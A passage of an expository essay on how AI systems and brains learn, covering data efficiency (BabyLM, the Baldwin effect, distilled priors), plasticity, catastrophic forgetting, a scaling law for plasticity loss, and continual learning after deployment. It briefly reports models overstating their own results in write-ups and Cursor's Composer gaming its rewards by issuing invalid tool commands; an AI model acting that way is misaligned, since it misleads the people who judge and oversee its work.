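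AI systems have done much worse at inventing training methods. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could match a recent human method they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also made the results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their scores are weaker evidence about the ability to invent one.

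This resembles the clumsiness that Kumar and colleagues predict, but it has other possible explanations. Experiments in AI are slow and noisy, and a model with well-organised knowledge could still choose the wrong experiments or stop too early. The literature on training methods is also large, so it isn't obvious that data are sparser here than in complexity theory. The contrast with the proofs may depend more on how quickly and reliably a model can find out that an idea is wrong.

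A more direct test would keep the skill the same and change only how often it appears in the training data, as with arithmetic in base 10 and base 9. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that language models do worse in base 9, but the models could be using either a separate mechanism for base 9 or a shared one with too little practice in it. Researchers could disable the units that handle carrying in base 10 and see whether accuracy falls equally in base 9. They could also train a model to use a new method of addition in base 10 and check whether its base 9 answers change. If neither intervention affected base 9, even though the model could add in both bases, that would be evidence of fracture.

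## Inherited structure and the amount of data needed to learn

Language models seem to do worst where their training data are sparse, yet children learn a first language from far less speech than a model would need. Perhaps children inherit structure that steers them towards the right generalisations. The comparison may also measure the wrong things, or engineers may not yet have found the best way to train a network on little data.

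### Words heard and words read

In BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. The first call for papers estimated that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. The main track therefore allows 100 million words. A smaller track allows 10 million, which a child would hear in about one and a half to five years.

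Current models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). One trillion words is 10,000 times BabyLM's upper limit, and a child who heard 7 million words a year would need about 143,000 years to hear a trillion.

This count covers only words, but children also see and touch the things people talk about, and their senses take in an enormous number of bits. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that this doesn't explain the gap, because most of the input is redundant, as it is for someone sitting in a room looking at a screen. It adds that blind or deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, which suggests no single sense is essential. But a blind child still touches things and talks with people, so experience beyond words could matter a great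 deal.

Children can also choose what to learn about and ask questions. In theory, a learner who picks the most informative examples may need exponentially fewer of them, which could explain the entire gap. But children will watch the same video hundreds of times, and the essay describes their exploration of a new game as largely random.

The count also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years over which evolution shaped brains. Genes could pass on an inductive bias that steers a child towards certain generalisations, but they couldn't pass on anything like a training set. The human genome holds at most 775 megabytes, nearly 8,000 times less than the 6 or so terabytes needed to store a trillion words of English.

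### How learning can guide evolution

Learning can help evolution find a good inductive bias, even though genes don't record what an animal learns. In 1896, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that if animals that quickly learn a useful skill leave more offspring, selection will favour genes that make the skill easier to learn, and parts of it may eventually become innate. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, showed in a simulation how powerful this Baldwin effect can be.

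Each simulated animal has a network with 20 possible connections, each either on or off. Only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations is useful, and an animal with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none. Without learning, selection cannot favor any animal over another until one has the full combination by chance.

In the version with learning, a gene can set its switch correctly, set it wrongly or leave it open. The population has 1,000 animals. At the start, about half of the genes leave their switches open, and the rest are evenly divided between right and wrong. During its life, each animal tries up to 1,000 random settings of its open switches and stops if it finds the good combination. If it has n tries left at that point, its fitness is

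1 + 19n/1000

so the fastest learners leave about 20 times as many offspring as animals that never succeed.

An animal with even one wrong switch can't succeed. That rules out all but about 3 of the first 1,000, since 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003. Suppose that an animal has ten switches set correctly and ten open. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to search, and the chance that 1,000 random tries include the right one is

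1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 0.62

The same calculation works for other numbers of open switches, as long as the genes set all the others correctly:

| Open switches | Combinations to search | Chance of success in 1,000 tries | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 9 | 512 | 86% | 11.6 |
| 5 | 32 | nearly 100% | 19.4 |
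| 1 | 2 | nearly 100% | 20.0 |

Learning therefore lets selection improve the genes gradually. Replacing one of ten open switches with a correct gene raises average fitness by almost half, so that gene tends to spread, even though animals don't pass on the settings they learn. Hinton and Nowlan report that their populations solved the problem with far fewer than a million animals. Evolution without learning never solved it, though they had chosen a problem that would be extremely hard for evolution alone.

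The table also shows why some learning remains. Going from five open switches to one raises fitness only from 19.4 to 20.0, so selection hardly favours setting the last few. Genes therefore end up fixing enough that the rest can be learned quickly.

In this model, inherited structure replaces data, because each correct gene halves the number of combinations left to search. A real learner would probably save less data this way, because it gets partial feedback and doesn't have to guess at random. The target in the simulation also never changes, which makes innate settings safer than they would be in a changing environment.

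### Evolving networks to learn quickly

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tested the Baldwin effect on small neural networks that learn by gradient descent. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Train every network in the population briefly on a task.
2. Score the networks after this training, and choose parents from the best three.
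3. Create the next generation by adding small random changes to the weights that the parents had before training.

Selection favours networks that learn well, but no learned weights pass to the next generation. In work by Shuvaev and colleagues, compressed genomes gave networks a head start on their original task and sped up learning on some new ones. In Midler and Vazquez's experiment, evolution sped up learning but gave no head start. This makes sense because they scored networks after training rather than before.

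One task was to balance a pole for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks balanced it for an average of 5, no better than untrained ones. In another task, networks learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. Evolution didn't improve the networks' initial performance on this task either. But when Midler and Vazquez trained the networks fully, those evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that hadn't evolved.

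Evolution used far more training than it saved. With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes per network, 4,000 generations come to 40 million passes. A species can spread that training over all its later members, but for a developer it would be worthwhile only if a great many models started from the result.

The experiment also doesn't show that evolved networks can generalise from fewer examples. Midler and Vazquez counted repeated passes through one set of facts, and the networks had evolved on that same set.

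The editors of eLife, which published the study, called it useful but judged the evidence incomplete. They also found it unclear how far the models differ from earlier ones. One reviewer wanted a comparison without selection, to show how much of the benefit comes from selection. The same reviewer thought it implausible that animals could inherit an entire set of weights.

The other reviewer suggested that evolution had only made the network's responses to all the items more distinct from one another. This would explain why the evolved networks learned to separate all the items at once, whereas ordinary networks learned to separate plants from animals before they separated birds from fish. If the reviewer is right, the evolved networks may learn quickly because they ignore what birds have in common, which would leave them with little basis for guessing about a new bird.

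### Giving a network a prior for language

A child could also inherit expectations about language in particular. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability that a learner gives to each hypothesis h before seeing any data d. The learner then updates it by the rule

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

A prior matters most when data are scarce. For example, a simple grammar might start out 100 times as probable as a complicated one, while the complicated one makes each sentence the learner hears twice as likely as the simple one does. The simple grammar is still ahead by 100 to 64 after six sentences, but it is behind by 100 to 128 after seven.

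McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to transfer such a prior to a network. They began with a Bayesian model that invents artificial languages by combining a few basic operations, such as joining and repeating, and makes simple languages more probable. One such language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They then put a network through 25,000 rounds of the following:

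1. Draw a language from the prior and generate two sets of strings from it.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on one set.
3. Test the copy on the other set, then adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy would learn this language better.

Like the Baldwin effect, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) improves a starting point according to how well learning goes from there, but it uses gradient descent instead of mutation and selection.

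McCoy and Griffiths tested the prepared network on 56 artificial languages. It learned from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian model, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many. When they removed repetition from the languages used to prepare the network, it did much worse on languages that require repetition. The preparation had therefore given the network the bias they intended, at least for artificial languages.

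The benefit almost disappeared when McCoy and Griffiths trained both kinds of network on 8.6 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. Perplexity on new sentences was 19.66 for the prepared network and 19.75 for the ordinary one, a difference of about 0.5%. The prepared network was usually better at deeply nested phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". On one grammar test, its advantage disappeared when the sentences had no such phrases (73.1% against 73.3%).

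A prior helps less when a network learns from a large amount of text, and English differs greatly from the artificial languages. With less text, the prior sometimes helped more, but the benefit depended on the network's size in a complicated way. The method also worked less well on transformers than on the older recurrent networks that McCoy and Griffiths used, so it may not carry over to current language models.

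*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) denies that the network acquired a prior. A Bayesian learner keeps weighing its prior against the data, whereas MAML changes only the network's initial weights. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network on each new language for just 6 to 15 passes. Well and colleagues trained it for longer and found that it overfitted, getting better at its training strings and worse at new ones.

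They also criticise the original test, which checked only the 25 most frequent strings in each language, many of which appear in the training data. Well and colleagues used a language in which every string is a run of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 examples with at most 16 As each, the network scored perfectly on the original test, but it correctly predicted where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 As. Training on 100,000 examples raised that limit to just 45. The Bayesian model learned the rule itself, which works at any length.

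The network did get well past 16, so it had learned to count to some extent. This fits the finding in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) that such preparation gives networks useful mechanisms, such as counters. Preparing a network on one well-chosen language could help as much as preparing it on 5,000.

A good starting point is still an inductive bias if it leads a network to some generalisations rather than others. It may even be a better model of what genes provide, since genes help build the brain a child starts with. But children hear speech for years without overfitting in this way, so a starting point whose benefits fade with more training can't be the whole explanation.

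### Training on a child's share of words

BabyLM tests how much a network can learn from the number of words a child encounters, without an evolved or distilled starting point. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models. That year the organisers also limited repetition, because children don't hear the same text dozens of times. A model in the main track could process at most a billion words in total, or about ten passes through 100 million words. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists the same limit for the 2026 competition.

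Some of the models did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, a grammar test. Each question is a pair of sentences, and the model should give the grammatical one a higher probability. On GLUE, which tests language understanding more broadly, the models fell short of both Llama and people.

Progress has also slowed in the main track. The best competition entry averaged 58.4 on language tasks, while the organisers' strongest baseline, based on the previous year's winner, scored 63.0. The most popular approach was curriculum learning, which presents training data in a planned order, often from easy to hard, but the most effective approaches changed the architecture or the training objective.

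Small models learn much less about the world than about grammar. EWoK tests basic world knowledge with questions on which guessing scores about 50%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 59.54, the highest in the main track at the time. Small models also learn words in a different order than children do. A similar model from the same project showed no reliable correlation with the ages at which children learn words, and the correlation for the organisers' ordinary GPT-2 model was negative.

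Input closer to a child's hasn't helped much so far. The only new model that used pictures scored below the organisers' own. In another track, models received feedback from a larger language model, but scores were generally higher with text alone. Captioned pictures and a language model's feedback are poor substitutes for a child's surroundings and an attentive parent, so these results are weak evidence about what richer input could do. Changing the style of the text doesn't seem to help much either. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues compared speech addressed to children with Wikipedia in three languages and found no consistent advantage for the speech (*Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, 2025).

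Training on something other than language might give a model a useful starting point for learning language. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a new BabyLM track for 2026 in English, Dutch and Chinese. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) used text from that track to test models that they had first trained on something else, such as piano music, artificial grammars, protein sequences or the patterns that cellular automata produce.

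Training first on music, grammars or the simpler automata lowered the error on language the most. In the best cases, a model needed only about 60% as many tokens to match one trained on language alone, even counting the tokens used in the first stage. Its weights also moved less during language training, which suggests that it started closer to a good solution.

But the lower error didn't reliably improve scores on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge, where any gains were about one percentage point. Random numbers also lowered the error slightly, so some of the benefit can't come from learning structure. Extra English text helped far more than any of the other material.

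BabyLM models have inductive biases from their architecture, optimiser and initial weights, even when those weights are random. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that inductive bias dominates what a model learns from so little data. A high score on BLiMP shows that a learner can pass without a built-in grammar, but, as Chemla and Nefdt object, the learner may have other helpful biases.

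### The nativist and empiricist readings

Nativists think that inherited structure explains the gap between children and models. For Chomsky's followers, that structure includes principles of grammar. They can cite *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, another comment on McCoy and Griffiths, which says that earlier models without language-specific priors always had much more data and easier tasks than children. The large gain on artificial languages also shows that the right bias can cut the number of examples a network needs by a factor of ten.

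Empiricists think general-purpose learning is enough. *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Validate Usage-Based Theories of Grammar Acquisition?* describes evidence that eight-month-olds can pick out words from continuous speech after very little exposure, using only how often sounds follow one another. However, the ability to learn this way could itself be inherited.

Empiricists can also argue that better methods will close the gap. BabyLM's most successful entries suggest that new objectives and architectures help, and nobody has yet given a model anything like a child's full experience. Larger networks might also help, because they learn more from each example. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* estimates that the brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections, about 1,000 times the number of weights in GPT-3. The essay proposes, as speculation, training enormous networks on small, varied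 datasets.

Nativists and empiricists agree that children inherit something, since even a large brain with a good learning rule comes from genes. They disagree about whether the inherited part is specific to language. Grimmer argues that ordinary training can't settle this disagreement, because engineers build in the empiricist answer by starting from random weights and supplying huge amounts of data.

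Grimmer proposes simulating the evolution of the starting weights instead. Slow learners would be more likely to die in childhood, so selection would favour fast learning and determine how much knowledge becomes innate. Grimmer models this pressure with a refined version of MAML. The results would support nativism if evolved networks started with expectations about particular subjects, and empiricism if they had only a better general ability to learn.

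However, the result would depend on the simulated world. A stable world with a short childhood should favour innate knowledge, while a changing one should favour flexible learning. MAML also adjusts every starting weight separately, and a genome is too small to specify each one. A test that applied to people would need realistic conditions and a genomic bottleneck.

If nativists are right, people's advantage over networks in generalising from few examples should be largest for patterns found in human languages and smaller for equally simple patterns that no human language uses. Better general training should still leave networks making some errors that children don't, and the right built-in structure should remove those errors. If empiricists are right, people should learn both kinds of pattern about equally fast, apart from the effects of practice. Larger networks, better objectives or richer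 input should also reduce the number of examples networks need in many subjects at once.

Researchers could test whether inherited structure helps children learn language from less data by teaching children and networks the same artificial languages from the same few sentences. Half of the languages would follow patterns found in human languages, and half would break them. Since the children would already know a language, the networks should first train on a similar amount of ordinary speech. Otherwise, an advantage the children gained from practice could be mistaken for an inherited one.

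## What can still change after training

Children keep learning after they master a first language. A language model's weights normally stop changing when developers release it, but people can still change its behaviour by adding text to its prompt, saving notes for it to reread or training it further.

### How a brain changes

The quickest changes affect the strength of existing synapses. Some fade within seconds, but others last. In 1973, Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that brief bursts of electrical stimulation in anaesthetised rabbits strengthened synapses for hours in the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming new memories. For the change to last much longer, the neuron generally has to make new proteins.

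Growing new synapses takes longer. They can appear within hours of a mouse practising a movement. Many disappear within days, while others last for months. This rewiring takes energy and material, and losing a connection may erase some of what the animal learned.

Sleep helps to preserve new memories. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that hippocampal neurons that had been active together while rats explored were more likely to be active together during subsequent sleep. When researchers later interrupted the bursts of activity in which such replay occurs, rats learned a maze more slowly. According to one influential theory, the hippocampus records an experience quickly and then replays it to the cortex, which changes slowly over weeks or years. The slow pace lets the cortex mix new memories with old ones without overwriting the old. The drawback of sleep is that the animal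 can't feed or watch for predators for several hours a day.

A critical period is an age range in which experience has an unusually strong and lasting effect on a particular brain circuit. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye in kittens of different ages. In the fourth or fifth week of life, three or four days of closure were enough to make the visual cortex respond mainly to the open eye. Closure had less effect on older kittens and none by about three months of age. Months of closure in adult cats made no detectable difference.

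The brain controls when these periods open and close. In the visual cortex, the critical period opens as neurons that inhibit other neurons mature. Later, a mesh of large molecules forms around many of these neurons. In 2002, Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved the mesh in adult rats, and closing one eye shifted the cortex's responses again. The adult cortex had therefore kept some ability to change, which the mesh helped limit. Closing a critical period gives later stages of processing a stable input, but it also makes problems harder to correct afterward, which is why doctors try to treat babies' cataracts early.

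### How a language model changes

In-context learning is the fastest way for a language model to adapt, because it needs only new text in the prompt. Suppose a prompt defines "dax" as "blue" and later asks for the colour of a dax car. When the model processes the second "dax", attention can find the first one and bring in information from the words after it. Transformers commonly learn a general version of this operation, called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed. The model learns this procedure during training, stores it in its weights, and applies it to the text in the prompt.

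A few examples in its context are often enough to teach a model a notation or a writing style. This also works over long texts. A context of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, and some models accept more than a million.

Learning several things in a row is harder. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google tested this by having models learn from context to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. With ordinary in-context learning, the models lost much of their ability in the first language once the second was introduced. A model can therefore use a text poorly even when it is still in the context.

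Stored notes can outlast a single conversation. A chatbot's memory feature can summarise a conversation and insert the summary into later ones, and coding tools often load a file of instructions at the start of each session. When a task outgrows the context, the model can write a summary and continue from that. These methods all change what the model reads without changing its weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out the advantage that people can simply delete a harmful document. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

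Fine-tuning changes the weights, and retraining from scratch replaces them all. Retraining lets developers mix old and new data thoroughly, but *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), describes it as too expensive for frequent updates.

| | How fast | How long it lasts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Animals** | | | |
| Changes in synaptic strength | Milliseconds to minutes | Seconds to years | Energy, and new proteins for lasting changes |
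| New and lost synapses | Hours to days | Days to years | Material, and possible loss of older learning |
| Consolidation during sleep | One night to years | Up to a lifetime | Hours of inactivity |
| Critical periods | Days to weeks of experience | Often a lifetime | Harder to correct later |
| **Language models** | | | |
| In-context learning | As fast as the model reads | Until the text leaves the context | More computation for every new token |
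| Stored notes | As soon as someone saves them | Until someone deletes them | Finding and rereading the right note |
| Fine-tuning | Often hours to days | Until developers change the weights again | Training, testing and possible forgetting |
| Retraining | Often weeks to months | Until a new model replaces it | Most of the cost of building a model |

In the brain, replay is thought to transfer what an animal learned quickly into slower, more permanent storage. A standard language model has no mechanism for transferring information from its context to its weights, so developers have to collect the useful experience and train the model on it.

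### Catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity

Chen and colleagues define catastrophic forgetting as a sharp fall in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones.

Training a network on a new task can make it fail at an old one even when the same weights could handle both. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, which start at a = 1 and b = 0. The old task needs a = 1 and doesn't depend on b, while the new task needs a + b = 3. Gradient descent on the new task changes both weights equally and stops at a = 2, b = 1, so the network can no longer do the old task. The setting a = 1, b = 2 would have solved both tasks, but the error on the new task is the same at either setting.

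Chen and colleagues sort the remedies for forgetting into three families. Rehearsal, the most direct, mixes old examples into the new training data, but developers have to store those examples, which may be private. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In the example, a penalty for changing a would push the network towards a = 1, b = 2. The third family freezes the old weights and adds new modules, as Kazanskii did in the 50-task experiment. This almost eliminates forgetting, but the new modules may benefit less from old knowledge.

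A network that has lost plasticity learns new data less efficiently, whether or not it has forgotten the old. Resetting all its weights to random values would restore its ability to learn but erase everything it knew. A network could also keep all its old skills and still need far more examples than it once did to learn a new one.

Researchers have known for more than two decades that neural networks can lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed that this also happens in modern networks. They trained networks on long sequences of image tasks, such as telling apart two new categories of photographs each time. On one sequence, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Smaller networks lost plasticity sooner. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation,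 regularly gives new random weights to a few units that contribute little.

These networks were fairly small and processed images. It was unclear whether language models trained on ordinary text would have the same problem, or whether large ones would avoid it.

### Eight languages and a Vietnamese test

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested this at the AI company Zyphra by training eight transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. It then repeated the cycle with new text in each language. One cycle took 40 billion tokens, and the longest runs reached 48 cycles.

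After each cycle, the researchers copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which is neither one of the eight languages in the cycle nor closely related to any of them. They measured the copy's error on separate Vietnamese text every 95 steps and discarded the copy when training ended. The original model never learned any Vietnamese, so each test measured how efficiently it could start learning the language.

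The score is the area under the curve of error against training steps (AUC). A smaller area means that the error fell sooner or further. To compare models of different sizes, the researchers calculated the change since the end of the first cycle. After cycle k it is

100 × (AUC_k − AUC₁) / AUC₁

For example, if the average error during the Vietnamese test was 2.70 after the first cycle and 2.73 after a later one, the change is +1.1%. A rising value means the model is getting worse at learning Vietnamese.

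Training on other languages at first helped the larger models. The 53-million-weight model's score improved by about 0.5%, and the largest model's by more than 1.5%. But every model eventually got worse, the two smallest starting right after the first cycle and the 83-million-weight model after the seventh.

The turning point was hard to locate because the score also depends on which language the model has just trained on. English was the best preparation for Vietnamese, for instance. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore added tests after Chinese and German, which prepare a model about as well as Russian does, and averaged each score with its neighbours. They took the lowest point of the resulting curve as the onset of plasticity loss and fitted this law:

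T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of weights and T is the number of blocks of 5 billion tokens before the onset. Doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8, and a tenfold increase delays it by a factor of about 6.7.

| Weights | Observed onset (blocks) | Onset from the formula (blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
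| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude from an exponent below 1 that larger size gives diminishing returns. But the exponent is only about 1.7 standard errors below 1 (the standard error is 0.10), so the eight data points are also consistent with an onset that grows in proportion to size.

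Developers usually mix their training data, so the researchers also trained the three smallest models on all eight languages at once. These models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese too, which shows that the problem can occur without abrupt switches between languages. The 27-million-weight model fell back to its starting score after 475 billion tokens of mixed training, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn. This delay is only approximate because the two starting scores come from different points in training.

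### No single cause

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ruled out the optimiser's running averages as the cause of the decline by resetting them before each task. They then measured three features of the networks that earlier work had linked to loss of plasticity or other training problems, but none of them followed the decline consistently.

The average size of the weights tended to grow during training. In the 53-million-weight model, it grew during the first seven cycles, while the model was improving. But in the 106-million-weight model, it shrank between cycles 8 and 20, while the model was getting worse.

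Some units in the feed-forward parts became dormant, meaning that their average activity was at most 1% of the average for their layer. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-weight model were dormant, as were nearly 80% in one layer of the 106-million-weight model. However, the 12-million-weight model kept declining after cycle 5 with no further rise in dormant units.

Attention also changed. The researchers measured how widely each attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer, spread its attention over earlier tokens. If p is the share that each token receives, the spread is

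−Σ p ln p

The entropy of a head's attention is 0 when one token gets all the attention and about 6.9 when 1,000 tokens get equal shares. A head near the maximum mostly averages all the tokens together, while one near 0 draws almost entirely on a single token. Averaging heads became more common before the decline in learning in the 106-million-weight model, but only after it in the 12-million-weight model.

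Each of these changes could reduce a network's usable capacity, and they may act together. But the study found only correlations and didn't test whether reversing any of these changes restores plasticity. It cites other work in which stronger weight decay preserved plasticity but raised pretraining error.

Loss of plasticity in trained networks is quite different from the end of a critical period in the brain. Specific mechanisms close a critical period in particular circuits at a fairly predictable age. Loss of plasticity is an unintended side effect of training that researchers cannot yet explain.

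### Extending the result to large models

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare their law with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, who found that models with a billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. The law predicts that this starts at 1.8 trillion. Springer and colleagues found no consistent sign of the problem in models with 7 billion weights after 2 trillion tokens, and the law predicts none before about 9 trillion. The agreement is encouraging, but many other formulas would have matched these two results.

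The predicted onset for larger models depends heavily on the choice of formula. Besides their power law, the researchers fitted a straight line and a logarithmic curve, in which each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of blocks. For a model with 100 billion weights, the power law puts the onset at about 81 trillion tokens, the straight line at 180 trillion and the logarithmic curve at 1.3 trillion. The power law best predicted each model from the other seven, with a typical error of 18 blocks, compared with 31 for the straight line and 25 for the logarithmic curve. That favours it within the tested range, but a model with 100 billion weights would be more than 300 times the size of the largest one tested.

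Developers of large models also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, whereas the researchers kept it constant after a short warm-up. Many large models use expert routing, which the tested models did not. Vietnamese was the only test language, and the score depends partly on how well a model starts on Vietnamese, not only on how quickly it improves.

Even if researchers could reliably predict the onset, they would not know when the problem becomes serious. The onset is the point where a model learns Vietnamese best, before it starts to get worse, and the changes up to that point were only a percent or two. A large model could pass its onset during pretraining and still be easy to fine-tune.

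### Joining fast and slow change

If the hippocampus learns quickly and the cortex slowly, an artificial network might benefit from a similar division. Some designs create one by letting a few weights change while the model is in use, a method known as test-time training.

Titans, a Google design from the end of 2024, adds a small memory network to a transformer. Each piece of text produces a key k and a value v, and the memory network M should output v when it receives k. Its error is ‖M(k) − v‖², and its weights W change while the model reads:

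S ← βS − η∇‖M(k) − v‖²

W ← (1 − α)W + S

Here η is the step size, β carries over part of the previous change, and α makes old memories fade. Unexpected text produces a large error and therefore a large change. The rest of the model learns through ordinary training which keys and values to produce, how much to store and how fast to forget. After fine-tuning, Titans answered more than 90% of questions correctly on a test that requires combining facts scattered through a million tokens.

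Behrouz and colleagues extended this in *Nested Learning*. They point out that in a standard transformer, attention adapts to every token, while the feed-forward weights never change in use. Their design, Hope, replaces the feed-forward part with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. Each block updates its weights once after a set length of text and keeps them fixed in between. The faster blocks pick up new material, and the slower ones retain useful information longer.

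In the test with Manchu and Kalamang, each additional rate of change helped the model retain the first language. With three, it did nearly as well as a model that had learned only one language. This is good evidence that slower-changing weights can reduce forgetting, but the largest model in the Titans experiments had only 760 million weights. Ordinary transformers were also better at recalling details from short texts than the version of Hope without attention. Such a model is also harder to serve, because thousands of users can share one set of frozen weights, but each user would need a separate copy of the weights that change.

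Fast-slow training needs no new architecture. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, by Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, treats the prompt as the fast part and the ordinary weights as the slow part. Written feedback improves the prompt, which stores the details of a task, while reinforcement learning adjusts the weights. On reasoning tasks, the combined method needed up to three times fewer examples than reinforcement learning alone and consistently reached higher final performance.

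Fast-slow training also left less for the weights to learn. Tiwari and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far a trained model's output probabilities had moved from the original's, and found up to 70% less movement than with reinforcement learning alone. The models forgot less and were better at learning the next task. When the subject kept changing, they continued to learn new tasks after models trained with reinforcement learning alone had stalled. Fast-slow training thus reduced both forgetting and loss of plasticity, which are separate problems.

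No method has proved best for every kind of change. In 2026, researchers compared eight methods on sequences of tasks in which new subjects appeared and old facts went out of date. Rewriting the prompt worked quickly on each new task but did worse on later ones. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, added knowledge steadily but was slow to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning adapted best to changed facts but was sensitive to unreliable rewards. Methods that compress the context, including one that updates the model's weights during use, made models cheaper to run but not much better at learning new tasks.

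### Whether any widely used model learns in use

The large general-purpose chatbots don't appear to change their weights as people use them. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described companies collecting feedback, training a new version, testing it and releasing it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, likewise says that a model's weights are frozen once it is deployed, and that praising it in a chat doesn't change them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), Patel still described the models as lacking basic learning abilities. Companies publish little about how often they update their models, so outsiders can't rule out frequent changes.

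The clearest partial exception is Composer, a model in the coding tool Cursor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe retraining it on how users respond, with a new version as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the announcement to March 2026. Each round works as follows:

1. Collect billions of tokens from people's use of the current version.
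2. Turn their reactions into rewards, for example according to whether they keep the model's edits.
3. Adjust all the weights by reinforcement learning.
4. Test the new version and release it if it hasn't become noticeably worse.

In a comparison with real users, this made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and users 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply. Responses also came 10.3% faster.

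Composer's weights are still fixed between releases, and everyone gets the same new version. If one programmer corrects a mistake, the correction becomes a tiny part of an update for all users, and the model may repeat the mistake in that programmer's next session. By contrast, an animal changes within seconds as a result of its own experience. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions for particular organisations, which would reduce this difference.

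Learning from users also introduced new faults. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to a tool, so the model learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

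Companies have other reasons to be cautious about models that keep learning after release. Transformer notes that malicious users could easily teach a racist message to a model that learned from every reply. A model's skills and its refusals of dangerous requests depend on the same weights, so later updates could erode the refusals. Tests done before release would then no longer describe the model in use. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that better memories and revised instructions will spread first, because people can inspect and undo them.

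### The argument over continual learning

Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills over time without losing old ones. According to Transformer, many researchers see its absence as a major obstacle to general-purpose AI, perhaps the biggest. Patel made an early version of this argument in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). After spending over a hundred hours building small tools with language models, Patel concluded that big companies were holding back on using them because the models lacked abilities needed to do a person's job, not because the companies were stodgy. In November 2026, Patel gave the example of GPT-6, which can solve famous mathematical problems but can't take over as Patel's video editor.

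According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed think a learner has to keep updating its approximations because the world is so much more complex than any learner or simulation. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments mainly tested whether networks could keep learning new tasks, so they support a cure for loss of plasticity more directly than a cure for catastrophic forgetting.

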